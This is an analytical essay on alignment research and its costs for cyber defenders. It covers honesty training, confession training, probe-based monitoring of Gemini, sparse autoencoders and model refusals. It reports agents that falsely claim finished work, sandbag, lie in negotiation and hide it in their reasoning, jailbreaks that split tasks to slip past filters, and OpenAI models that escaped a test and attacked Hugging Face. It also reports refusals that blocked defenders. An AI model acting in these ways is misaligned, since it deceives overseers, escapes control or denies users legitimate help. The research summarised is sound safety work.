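A study that OpenAI released in June 2026 comes closer to showing a real negative tax. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained a model on fifteen traits they considered beneficial, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and making assumptions and uncertainty visible. A language model wrote each training conversation by combining a trait with one of twelve subject areas, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

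In one case, a user writing about turmeric and Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. In a good answer, the assistant withdraws the claim, doesn't invent a replacement, and says what the evidence does support. In another case, a director wants the lights on 620 warehouse robots made brighter within 50 minutes, which would require a firmware update. In a good answer, the assistant looks for a safer workaround or updates only a few robots that are charging, and it states the remaining risk.

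These conversations made up 5% of the training mix, and OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning data made up the other 95%. The baseline started from the same model and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on standard data. Both models therefore went through modern post-training, and they differ only in that 5%. The standard data may include some safety training, so the comparison measures the tax of adding these conversations, not the tax of alignment as a whole.

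The trained model's average score on new conversations of the same kind rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Jagadeesh and colleagues then ran 53 other evaluations, which cover deception, cheating on tasks, safety, health advice and similar matters. The trained model did better on 44 of them, or 83%, and its average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The model improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used material from real users' conversations, but by an average of only 3.6 points, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

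The rewards seem to have mattered more than the conversations. Training with the trait rewards significantly improved results on seven of ten representative evaluations, while training on the same conversations with rewards for general helpfulness and instruction-following significantly improved none. A version whose special conversations were all about health also improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Its score for not cheating on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

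Most of these evaluations measure alignment or benefit to users, which a sceptic could call circular, since a model trained to be honest ought to do better on tests of honesty. But the study also measured general capability:

| Test | Baseline | With trait training | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
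| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The model improved on all four tests, though the gains in mathematics and instruction following could be due to chance. The coding result is the most interesting for defenders. The model may have improved at coding because a model that fakes fewer passing tests produces more real fixes, but the study doesn't test this.

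Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no loss of capability, and that caution seems right. The study's error bars reflect variation between test items, not between repeated training runs, so luck in a single run might explain part of the gains. Training on the conversations might also have improved the coding score, regardless of what the team rewarded. A comparison with the general-helpfulness version would have been useful here too, but none of its ten reported evaluations tests capability. And honesty was only part of the training, so nobody can say how much of any gain came from it.

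The training also raised the model's refusal rate from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% across the alignment evaluations. The second increase may be appropriate, since many of those requests were unsafe. To check whether refusals explained the results, the team compared scores only on items that both models had answered. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

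That average combines gains on some tests with almost no change on others. Among answered items, the score rose by 0.167 on new truthfulness conversations and by 0.072 on deceptive use of tools. It fell by 0.003 on a test of deception in the model's written reasoning and rose by only 0.002 on a test of scheming (pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). On those last two tests, the trained model's advantage seems to have come mostly from declining the task, which is of little use to a security team if the task was legitimate.

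The trained model was also harder to corrupt. When it was prompted to give bad medical advice, its average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.119, compared with 0.251 for the baseline. It also kept more of its good behaviour after harmful retraining, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the advantage may come from reinforcement learning in general.

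### Training models to confess

The beneficial-traits study rewards honesty in the answer itself, where it competes with everything else that raises the answer's score. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from another OpenAI team, describes a way to reward honesty separately. The model first does its task. It is then told to write a "confession", a report listing what a good answer should have achieved, whether its answer achieved it, and any uncertainties or judgement calls. A judge model scores the report only for honesty. If the model cheated on the task and admits it, it is rewarded for the admission and keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.

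Taking the reward back after a confession would teach the model to hide its cheating. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest solution passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick passes them 50% of the time, so training favours the trick. The model could then try to fool the judge of the confession as well, perhaps again with a 50% chance. But an admission is easy to write, because the model can point to the trick, and easy for the judge to check. As long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time, the model earns more reward by admitting the trick than by trying to fool the judge.

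Barak and colleagues tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, for instance a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its length, and the judge became worse at spotting failed answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising and ended near 100%. In the letter example, the model stated plainly in its confession that its answer had missed the word counts.

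A later analysis of other kinds of misbehaviour found that training made the model's confessions more likely to identify the bad behaviour as a failure. Before this training, the model had often said it was unsure. The exception was sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it did so to avoid a rule blocking the release of models that scored above 50%.

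Confessions also work less well when the model is confused than when it has cheated on purpose, because it can't report a mistake it hasn't noticed. This is a serious gap for defenders, since an agent that unknowingly misreads a network diagram won't report the error.

The method gets the model to report its bad answers but doesn't prevent them. The letter still had the wrong word counts, and the user only learned that it did. Barak and colleagues give no figures on whether the training changed the quality of the answers, so their results don't demonstrate a negative tax in the strict sense. The judge doesn't need to know the correct answers, so a developer can add confessions to all its reinforcement learning and avoid the work of building special honesty exercises.

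### When agents say the work is done

Knowing that an answer is bad is most useful when checking it would take hours, as it does with agents' work. Several 2026 studies compare what agents did with what they reported doing.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) measures both task success and honesty with a benchmark called OverclaimBench. Agents often left requested work undone, and their reports were commonly misleading about it. The study suggests that this comes from how agents are rewarded in training. On easy training tasks, agents both do the work and say it is done, so the reward doesn't separate the two. On long or tedious tasks, the work takes much more effort, but claiming to have done it doesn't. A grader may even score a report that claims full coverage above one that admits a gap, in which case training discourages honesty. The study didn't test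 this explanation, though it notes that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

If the explanation is right, some ordinary training for usefulness makes models less honest, and honesty training would partly repair that damage. The gain from honesty training would then look large compared with a model trained in that ordinary way, but smaller compared with a model whose graders had checked its work.

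*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts false claims by type. The largest group, 235 claims (69.3%), overstated what the agent had achieved. In 110 of those, the agent presented unfinished work as complete. One agent changed a web form and the server code behind it, saw the program build without errors, and reported "All changes are in place", although the changed component didn't cover the workflow the task required. In a database task, an agent had to create the same indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. It declared all tasks complete after two tests passed, but for some existing key structures its code stopped before creating the indexes.

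Asking a model to be honest takes much less effort than training it to be, but it may not work. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents negotiate over work on behalf of employees. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague, and their agents can get them the other task only by deceiving someone, revealing the confidential reason or declining to explain. Without an instruction to be honest, 30 agents made false claims, and 28 did when a sentence asking for honesty was added. The instruction changed the agents' written reasoning more, with only 12 of the 28 acknowledging there that the claim was false before making it, compared with 21 of the 30 without the instruction. This made the lies harder to detect from the reasoning.

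The experiment also shows that honesty can put a user at a disadvantage, because an agent that won't mislead or break a confidence may fail to get its user the preferred task. Defenders seldom face that conflict with their own tools, because they don't want those tools to deceive them, even though they may want to deceive attackers with decoys.

### What a security team would gain

False alarms use up analysts' time, and a model that is honest about its confidence could save some of it. In an invented example, an agent finds 200 suspected flaws in a company's software. Twenty have an 80% chance of being real, 60 have a 20% chance and 120 have a 2% chance, so about 30 are real. Each check takes half an hour, so the team can do 80 checks in the 40 hours it has.

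| What the agent reports | What the team checks | Real flaws found, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, each described as confirmed | 80 picked at random | 12 |
| Only those more likely real than not | 20 | 16 |
| All 200, each with its true probability | The 80 most likely | 28 |

The agent's skill at finding flaws is the same in every row, but calibrated reporting more than doubles the number of real flaws the team finds in its 40 hours.

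The middle row shows why abstention, which does well on quizzes that penalize wrong answers, suits this job less. Staying silent loses no points on a quiz, but a security team that never hears about a 20% suspicion may leave a real hole open. If a missed flaw takes 50 hours to clean up on average, a half-hour check is worthwhile whenever the chance of a flaw is above 1%. So a developer who trains a model to stay silent below 50% or 75% confidence could make it less useful to defenders, even as it hallucinates less. Defenders need the model to report uncertain findings and let them choose the threshold for checking.

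OpenAI's agents try to reproduce each suspected flaw, which removes false alarms without depending on the model's honesty about its confidence. But the agents can't reproduce many of the findings, and for those the team has to rely more on the model's reports.

Truthful reports of unfinished work probably matter even more. If an agent says it has patched a flaw when it hasn't, the team closes the ticket and the flaw stays open. The database agent's mistake is the kind an attacker hopes for, because the code worked in the tested cases and failed under a condition nobody had checked. With an accurate report ("two tests passed, existing keys not checked"), the team knows where to look next.

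Honest agents would also help attackers, but perhaps less than they help defenders. Attackers soon learn whether a break-in worked from whether they gain access, whereas defenders may learn that a patch was incomplete only after an intrusion. If that is right, truthful reporting is one of the few gains from alignment work that favours defenders, even when both sides use the same model.

The argument is untested so far, because none of the studies above measured the hours that honesty training saves a security team or the flaws a team missed because an agent overstated its work. The beneficial-traits study comes closest, because its engineering conversations include incident response and its model got better at software tasks. But none of the evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues name is a cyber-defence task, and the rise in refusals could cancel some of the benefit in cyber defence. A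 direct test would give the baseline and the trained model the same queue of security alerts and compare analyst hours, missed intrusions and false reports of completed work.

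## Whether interpretability work has improved models

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, whereas preference training and honesty training start from what the model writes. Interpretability work could improve a product by changing how the model behaves, making safety checks cheaper to run, or helping developers find out sooner why something has gone wrong.

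### Probes and sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A probe is a small classifier that uses these activations to predict one property, such as whether a statement is false. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the same formula that RLHF applies to the difference between two reward scores. The developer sets the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. The probe can succeed only if the activations already contain the relevant information.

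A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained without labels. It converts the list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt list and, in one common design, the number of non-zero entries in the longer one. The longer list's entries are called latents, and SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, have from about 16,000 to a million of them. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one concept, and some seem to. For example, one Gemma latent responds to the phrase "living room". An SAE might reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe detects only what its developer chose to look for.

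### Using activations to make answers more truthful

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to improve answers this way in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They used LLaMA 7B, a small base model, and TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The best probe distinguished true answers from false ones with 83% accuracy, although the model often gave false answers.

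Li and colleagues then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and, while the model was writing, added a fixed shift to the output of each:

shift = α · σ · θ

Here θ is the direction from the average false answer to the average true one, σ is how much activations normally vary in that direction, and α sets the strength. The model's score was the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so the model couldn't earn a high score by always replying "I have no comment".

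The shift raised the score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt instead raised it to 49.5%, without access to the model's internals, and the two methods together reached 51.4%. With a stronger shift, the model was less helpful because it declined to comment more often. On Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, the share of true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from 93% to 84%.

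The shift has a small negative alignment tax compared with the unaltered model. It raised LLaMA's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 35.7% to 40.2%, and it adds almost no computation because developers can build it into the weights. But a better prompt scored higher than the shift on TruthfulQA. Anyone with an open-weight model, including an attacker, can use either method.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to reduce false claims in a model's long answers. In *Features as Rewards*, they used activations to train the model instead of adjusting it as it writes. The usual way to reward accuracy is to have a large model check every claim with web searches, which is expensive, so they trained probes to imitate those checks.

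Their system has four probes. As Gemma 3 12B writes, one probe marks each factual claim and another estimates the chance that it is false. If that chance is high, the model receives a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning uses these scores as rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable model, labelled the probes' training examples. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly would have cost $344,000.

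The full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original Gemma. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from corrections and retractions that resolved false claims. The remaining 35 came from the corrections staying in the text, which led the model to make fewer false claims in what it wrote next.

That last effect occurs even without the new training. The original model made about 31% fewer false claims with the same monitoring and its own corrections inserted. If it made 100 false claims without monitoring, adding monitoring and corrections would leave about 69, and the full system would leave 42. The full system also drafts each correction 32 times and uses the probes to choose the best, so it takes more compute to run.

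General ability stayed about the same. MMLU fell by 2 points, and nine other benchmarks changed by a point or less. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answers 50.9% of the time. The trained model also made as many factual claims per answer as before, so it had not become more accurate by saying less. These results show better honesty with almost no loss of capability, and a much cheaper way to train for honesty. Whether the alignment tax is negative depends on how heavily the user penalises false claims, as it did in the quiz scores for OpenAI's models.

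The monitoring missed 44% of the trained model's false claims, and 15% of the claims it flagged were not false. When it did catch a false claim, the model responded inadequately 42% of the time. Gemini both labelled the training examples and graded the final results, so any mistakes it made in labelling could recur in the grading, though the team checked samples by hand.

Training against a probe also risks teaching the model to fool it. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They believe this worked, but say longer training could change the result.

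A security team could use the same method to check vulnerability reports claim by claim, though the Goodfire experiments covered subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemma is an open-weight model, so an attacker could use the method too, but would probably gain less from it, as with honesty training.

### Cheaper monitoring for cyber misuse

Probes can also reduce the running cost of a safeguard. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The usual alternative, a second language model that reads every request, could double the cost of the service. A probe uses activations that Gemini already computes, and the team estimates that it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language-model classifier.

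Plain linear probes failed on long prompts because they average their token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten consecutive tokens ask for an attack and score +5 each, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.94, so the probe misses the attack. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, which here is +5. On prompts of up to about a million tokens, the plain probe missed 99% of attacks and the selected probe missed 3%.

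The table compares the selected probe with two language-model classifiers. It also includes a probe designed by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. All figures are error rates in per cent.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | AlphaEvolve probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding requests | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
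| False alarms: ordinary coding requests in very long prompts | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| False alarms: harmless security requests | 14.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 19.7 | 13.1 | 11.5 | 6.6 |
| Missed: direct requests for attacks | 8.6 | 16.0 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 6.1 | 13.4 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Missed: attacks built up over a conversation | 13.5 | 20.9 | 26.3 | 32.1 |
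| Missed: attacks using known jailbreaks | 8.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 11.3 |
| Missed: attacks that Gemini rewrote as stories | 20.7 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 27.6 |
| Weighted overall error | 2.04 | 2.21 | 2.64 | 2.53 |

(Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.)

Kramár and colleagues write that another of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results its overall error is 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. A fairer summary is that the probes come close to the language models at a tiny fraction of the cost, with wide margins of error.

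The overall score also reflects Google's priorities. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on an ordinary request 25 times as heavily as one on a harmless security request. That makes sense for a product whose users mostly ask about things other than security, but a security team would weight the errors differently. The selected probe flagged about half as many harmless security requests as Flash. The evidence for conversations is weaker. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have had only 61 conversations, with seven false alarms from the probe and twelve from Flash.

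In a cascade, the probe classifies cases where its score is clearly high or clearly low, and the language model classifies the rest. One cascade using Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. If a language-model classifier doubles the cost of a service, Leike would call that a 100% tax. The cascade would reduce that tax to about 2%, and the probe alone would reduce it to less than 0.01%.

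This is a large saving compared with monitoring the same product with a language model, but it doesn't make Gemini more capable. Compared with an unmonitored Gemini, the tax is still positive, because the probe costs something to run and flags some harmless requests. The work helps defenders who use the monitored product by making it cheaper and, on these tests, less likely to flag legitimate security work. An attacker who runs an open-weight model gains nothing from a misuse probe and can leave it out. Kramár and colleagues say their findings have informed the probes Google runs on Gemini.

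### What sparse autoencoders failed to add

All the gains so far came from probes, which can be useful without explaining much about how a model works. Many researchers had expected more from sparse autoencoders, but Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported disappointing results with them in 2025. Four members of that team had also worked on the Gemini probes.

They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests from Gemma 2 9B's activations, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks absent from the training data. They expected classifiers built on a few SAE latents to generalize better than a linear probe on the raw activations, because a classifier limited to a few concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

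The linear probe did better than the classifiers that used latents from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, was over 0.999 on the new material. Classifiers using a single latent couldn't fit the training data well. Those using about 20 could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new material. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

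Harmful intent might have been a poor test, since it is a vague concept that may not match any small set of latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) covered 113 classification tasks, from judging grammar to guessing which headlines had made the front page. It tested whether a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data would get better results on new data if SAE classifiers were added to the options.

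With plenty of training data, the practitioner would have chosen the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would have dropped slightly. The SAE classifier also brought no average improvement when data were scarce or when one class was rare. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations did better than the SAE classifier when some training labels were wrong, and usually when the test data differed from the training data. For example, the "living room" latent identified the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

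One result depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When all the classifiers used only the activations for the last token of a prompt, SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. Their share rose to 19.6% when they alone could use the whole prompt, then fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues let the competing methods use it too. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the study, says that promising SAE results repeatedly disappeared when the researchers found a strong alternative.

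A later study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), raises doubts about whether SAEs find the right concepts. On artificial data with known features, SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features. On real activations, SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored as well on interpretability as fully trained ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct a model's activations fairly well and produce readable latents without having found the features that generated the data.

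These studies found no gain in capability and no reduction in the alignment tax. A linear probe is a sensible first choice for detecting a known kind of misuse. The results are less informative about exploration, where nobody has labels yet, and Smith and colleagues still expect SAEs to be useful there.

### Finding faults in models and data

The best evidence for that use comes from the same project. Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. One of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. A classifier could have scored well by learning this difference instead of detecting harm, so the team removed it and other formatting differences.

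This also complicates the comparison with linear probes, because the probe benefited from data that the SAE had helped clean. Smith and colleagues say that, using only linear probes, they might never have noticed the fault unless they had read through the data.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults with an SAE, but they could also find them without one. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, a latent that responds to punctuation told the two apart surprisingly well, because the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The team made the same discovery with an ordinary classifier by running it over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

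The study also examined CoLA, a widely used set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result disagreed with 25% of the labels. The problem had shown up with both a single SAE latent and logistic regression. On the disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the language models' vote far more often than logistic regression did, which is one of the few results in the study that favour SAEs.

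Neither team measured how much time the SAE saved, so the claim that it sped up diagnosis rests on the researchers' impressions. The SAE directly improved their understanding of the data. That understanding can lead to a better classifier later, but it isn't a gain in the language model's capability.

Simple tools can also help to diagnose models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his Google DeepMind team stopped aiming for a complete account of how models work and chose tasks with measurable results. He cites Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition can make the model's safety results misleading. In that research, simple steering, which shifts activations much as Li and colleagues did, worked better than more complex methods.

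Finding faults in data could be especially useful to defenders, because they often have to train detectors for phishing or malicious code on harmful examples from one source and harmless examples from another. If the detector learns an accidental difference between the sources, an attacker may be able to evade it with a trivial change, such as adding a question mark. A security team could check its data with the SAEs already available for Gemma, even if its detector uses another model. Attackers can download the same SAEs, but they need them less unless they train their own detectors.

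## How refusals and filters hinder cyber defenders

An analyst who finds an unknown program on a company server wants to know how it survives a restart. Someone writing malware may ask the same question in the same words. *Defensive Refusal Bias* gives the example "how does this persistence mechanism work?", and a model that sees only this question cannot tell who is asking. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, lists other routine defensive jobs with the same problem, such as studying an exploit to estimate how far the damage could spread, or taking apart an attacker's tools to detect them next time. Defenders often have to include the exploit, the malware or a list of attack commands in their request.

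CNA, a news outlet, reports that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into treating an attack as legitimate defence work. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for known flaws past Fable 5.1's filters. In ten sessions, its testers hid their overall aim from Fable by splitting the task into small requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as requests for a fix and a test to verify it. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well on their own.

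A developer therefore can't allow every request that looks defensive. Anthropic tries to decide what to allow by whether attackers or defenders gain more from a skill. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but its filters block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. This rule suits a software company better than a hospital, which mostly runs other companies' programs and has no source code to search.

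### Refusals in a defence competition

Scale AI, a company that makes training data and tests for AI developers, tried to measure how often models refuse to help defenders. Its study used 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Three models from 2024 answered the requests: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. A program then searched the answers for phrases common in refusals, such as "I'm unable to". The study puts flat refusals, polite deflections and advice too vague to use in one category.

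| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With an attack word | 30.5% |
| Without an attack word | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authority | 21.8% |
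| Without a claim of authority | 11.6% |
| With both an attack word and a claim of authority | 50.0% |

The attack words come from a list of eleven, including "exploit", "payload" and "shell". Claims of authority include mentions of the competition, of permission, or of the blue team (the defending side). The models refused requests with such claims almost twice as often as others. The team suggests that mentioning permission may mark a request as sensitive, and that models may have learned to treat phrases such as "I'm a security researcher" as suspicious because people use them in jailbreaks. Learning to do so would be sensible, since a model can't check the claim.

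The team also rewrote refused requests to remove the claim of authority while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one example, Llama refused to write a tool for a "cybersecurity competition try-out" but agreed when the rewritten request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge". Campbell adds that the models were slightly more willing to help when a request described an attack already under way, but this effect disappeared if the request also included an attack word or a claim of authority.

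### How far to trust the figures

Some of the most striking percentages are based on few cases. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word and that the models refused about 36 of them, so nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without one. Vocabulary therefore can't explain most of the refusals, although Campbell calls it the strongest signal in the data. The classifiers the team trained to predict refusals support this. One that used only attack words and claims of authority had an AUC of 0.572, little better than guessing, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request reached 0.827.

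The 50% refusal rate for requests with both features seems to come from five refusals in about ten requests. The drop after rewriting is also small, at about ten refusals. Models don't always answer the same request the same way, so some of those refusals would probably have disappeared if the team had resent the original wording, and the paper reports no such control.

The comparisons also don't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the wording. The study assigns tasks by keyword, and "exploit" is both an attack word and a keyword for vulnerability assessment. "Pentest", meaning an authorised test attack, counts as a claim of authority, but it also names an activity that models may treat as risky. Students probably mention permission more often when their request sounds bad, which would raise the refusal rate for requests that mention it even if the claim itself had no effect.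 Some of the requests are also only loosely defensive. The rewritten example asks for a program that tries default passwords on every web application in a network, which is an attacker's tool even when students use it for training.

Detecting refusals by text pattern adds another error, because a helpful answer might easily contain a pattern such as "could be used for". Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found refusals in 35%, while the program had flagged 50%. *Defensive Refusal Bias* concludes that its rates are upper bounds. But the program flagged only 12.2% of all the answers, so this sample can't have been typical. If the researchers took half of it from flagged answers and half from the rest, the reported 80% agreement means that 35 of the 100 flagged answers were not refusals and 5 of the 100 others were. At those error rates, the mistakes would nearly cancel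 across the whole dataset, leaving the overall refusal rate at about 12%. But the differences between types of request would shrink. If the error rates were the same for every type, the models refused requests with attack words about twice as often as others, instead of 2.7 times as often.

Even an accurate refusal rate would not show how much the refusals hurt the defence, because a student can reword a refused question, look up the command or ask a teammate. The researchers planned to compare each student team's refusal rate with its competition score but give no result. The paper argues that an autonomous agent would suffer more, because it might leave a system exposed while reporting the job complete. That is plausible given how often agents overstate their work, but the study tested only single questions and answers.

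Finally, the models are old, and refusals learned in training have since become rare, at least in Anthropic's tests. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API (the interface for other companies' software) and 0.34% on the claude.ai website. Those tests cover 16 policy areas, so the results are weak evidence about security work in particular. Anthropic also ran them without the production filters, which now account for much of the blocking.

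### Hugging Face's blocked investigation

Log analysis drew no refusals in the competition, but hosted models blocked it during a real intrusion in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between internal groups of servers over a weekend. The company's own language models, which sort its security alerts, helped detect the intrusion.

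To find out what the agent had done, the security team wanted to run AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the attacker had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried frontier models through commercial APIs. But the analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

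The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says its AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Its later timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions over more than four days. The attacker had split up and encrypted much of its code, and the team used open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, to decipher most of it.

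Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the attack. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, had escaped from a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test and run it without the production classifiers. The attacking models therefore ran without the kind of safeguard that had blocked the defenders' requests, though Hugging Face doesn't say whose filters those were.

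Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. It added that "this is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was sharing its experience with the providers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, was more forceful in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), saying that defenders in the middle of an incident can't have tools refuse to examine malicious code or have their accounts flagged. His business is built on open models, and he had opposed restrictions on them before.

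OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI says its classifiers refuse members less often on tasks such as malware analysis. It encouraged other defenders to apply but did not announce looser filters for everyone else. When CNA asked whether safeguards were hindering security work, OpenAI pointed to its announcement and Anthropic did not immediately respond. Outside experts disagreed about the remedy. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London warned that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers have capable models puts the defenders at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, agreed that the filters were creating an opening for competitors but wanted developers to change who gets which capabilities instead of removing safeguards.

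On 1 September, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1's filters block less of ordinary customers' incident response, containment and patching of known flaws than Fable 5's did. Anthropic credits a revised safeguards policy and doesn't present the change as a response to Hugging Face.

The case shows that filters can block a legitimate investigation when it matters, but not how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't publish the number of blocked requests or how much time it lost. The switch to GLM-5.2 also can't be counted entirely as an alignment tax, because running the model locally kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face calls this a second benefit, and a careful team might want it even if no hosted model ever refused.

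### Rerouting to an older model

OpenAI and Anthropic often reroute flagged requests to an older, less capable model instead of blocking them. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how this worked in April 2026 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When a classifier detected suspicious security activity, GPT-5.2 took over the whole request. The user could see the change in a notice and in the response logs. Repeated flags could send every request from the account to the older model until the user went through verification or the restriction expired.

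If software calls OpenAI's models directly, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw the customer's access to a model when suspicious security traffic exceeds a threshold, and requests then return an error. A security company whose product sends malware to such a model all day would have to arrange access in advance.

Anthropic screens traffic with a cascade of a probe and a language-model classifier, much like the one in Google's experiments. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that the cascade flags, and the apps tell the user when this happens. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its Messages API did not fall back to another model by default, so agents built on it needed their own way to handle blocked requests.

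According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the filters check files, search results, the model's memory and material from connected applications, as well as the user's question. A harmless question about a log can therefore trigger a switch to another model if the log contains attack commands. Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5, have narrower filters than the Fable models. Requests for exploits, test attacks or scans of compiled programs may still trigger a switch, but both Opus models can scan source code and sort reported flaws.

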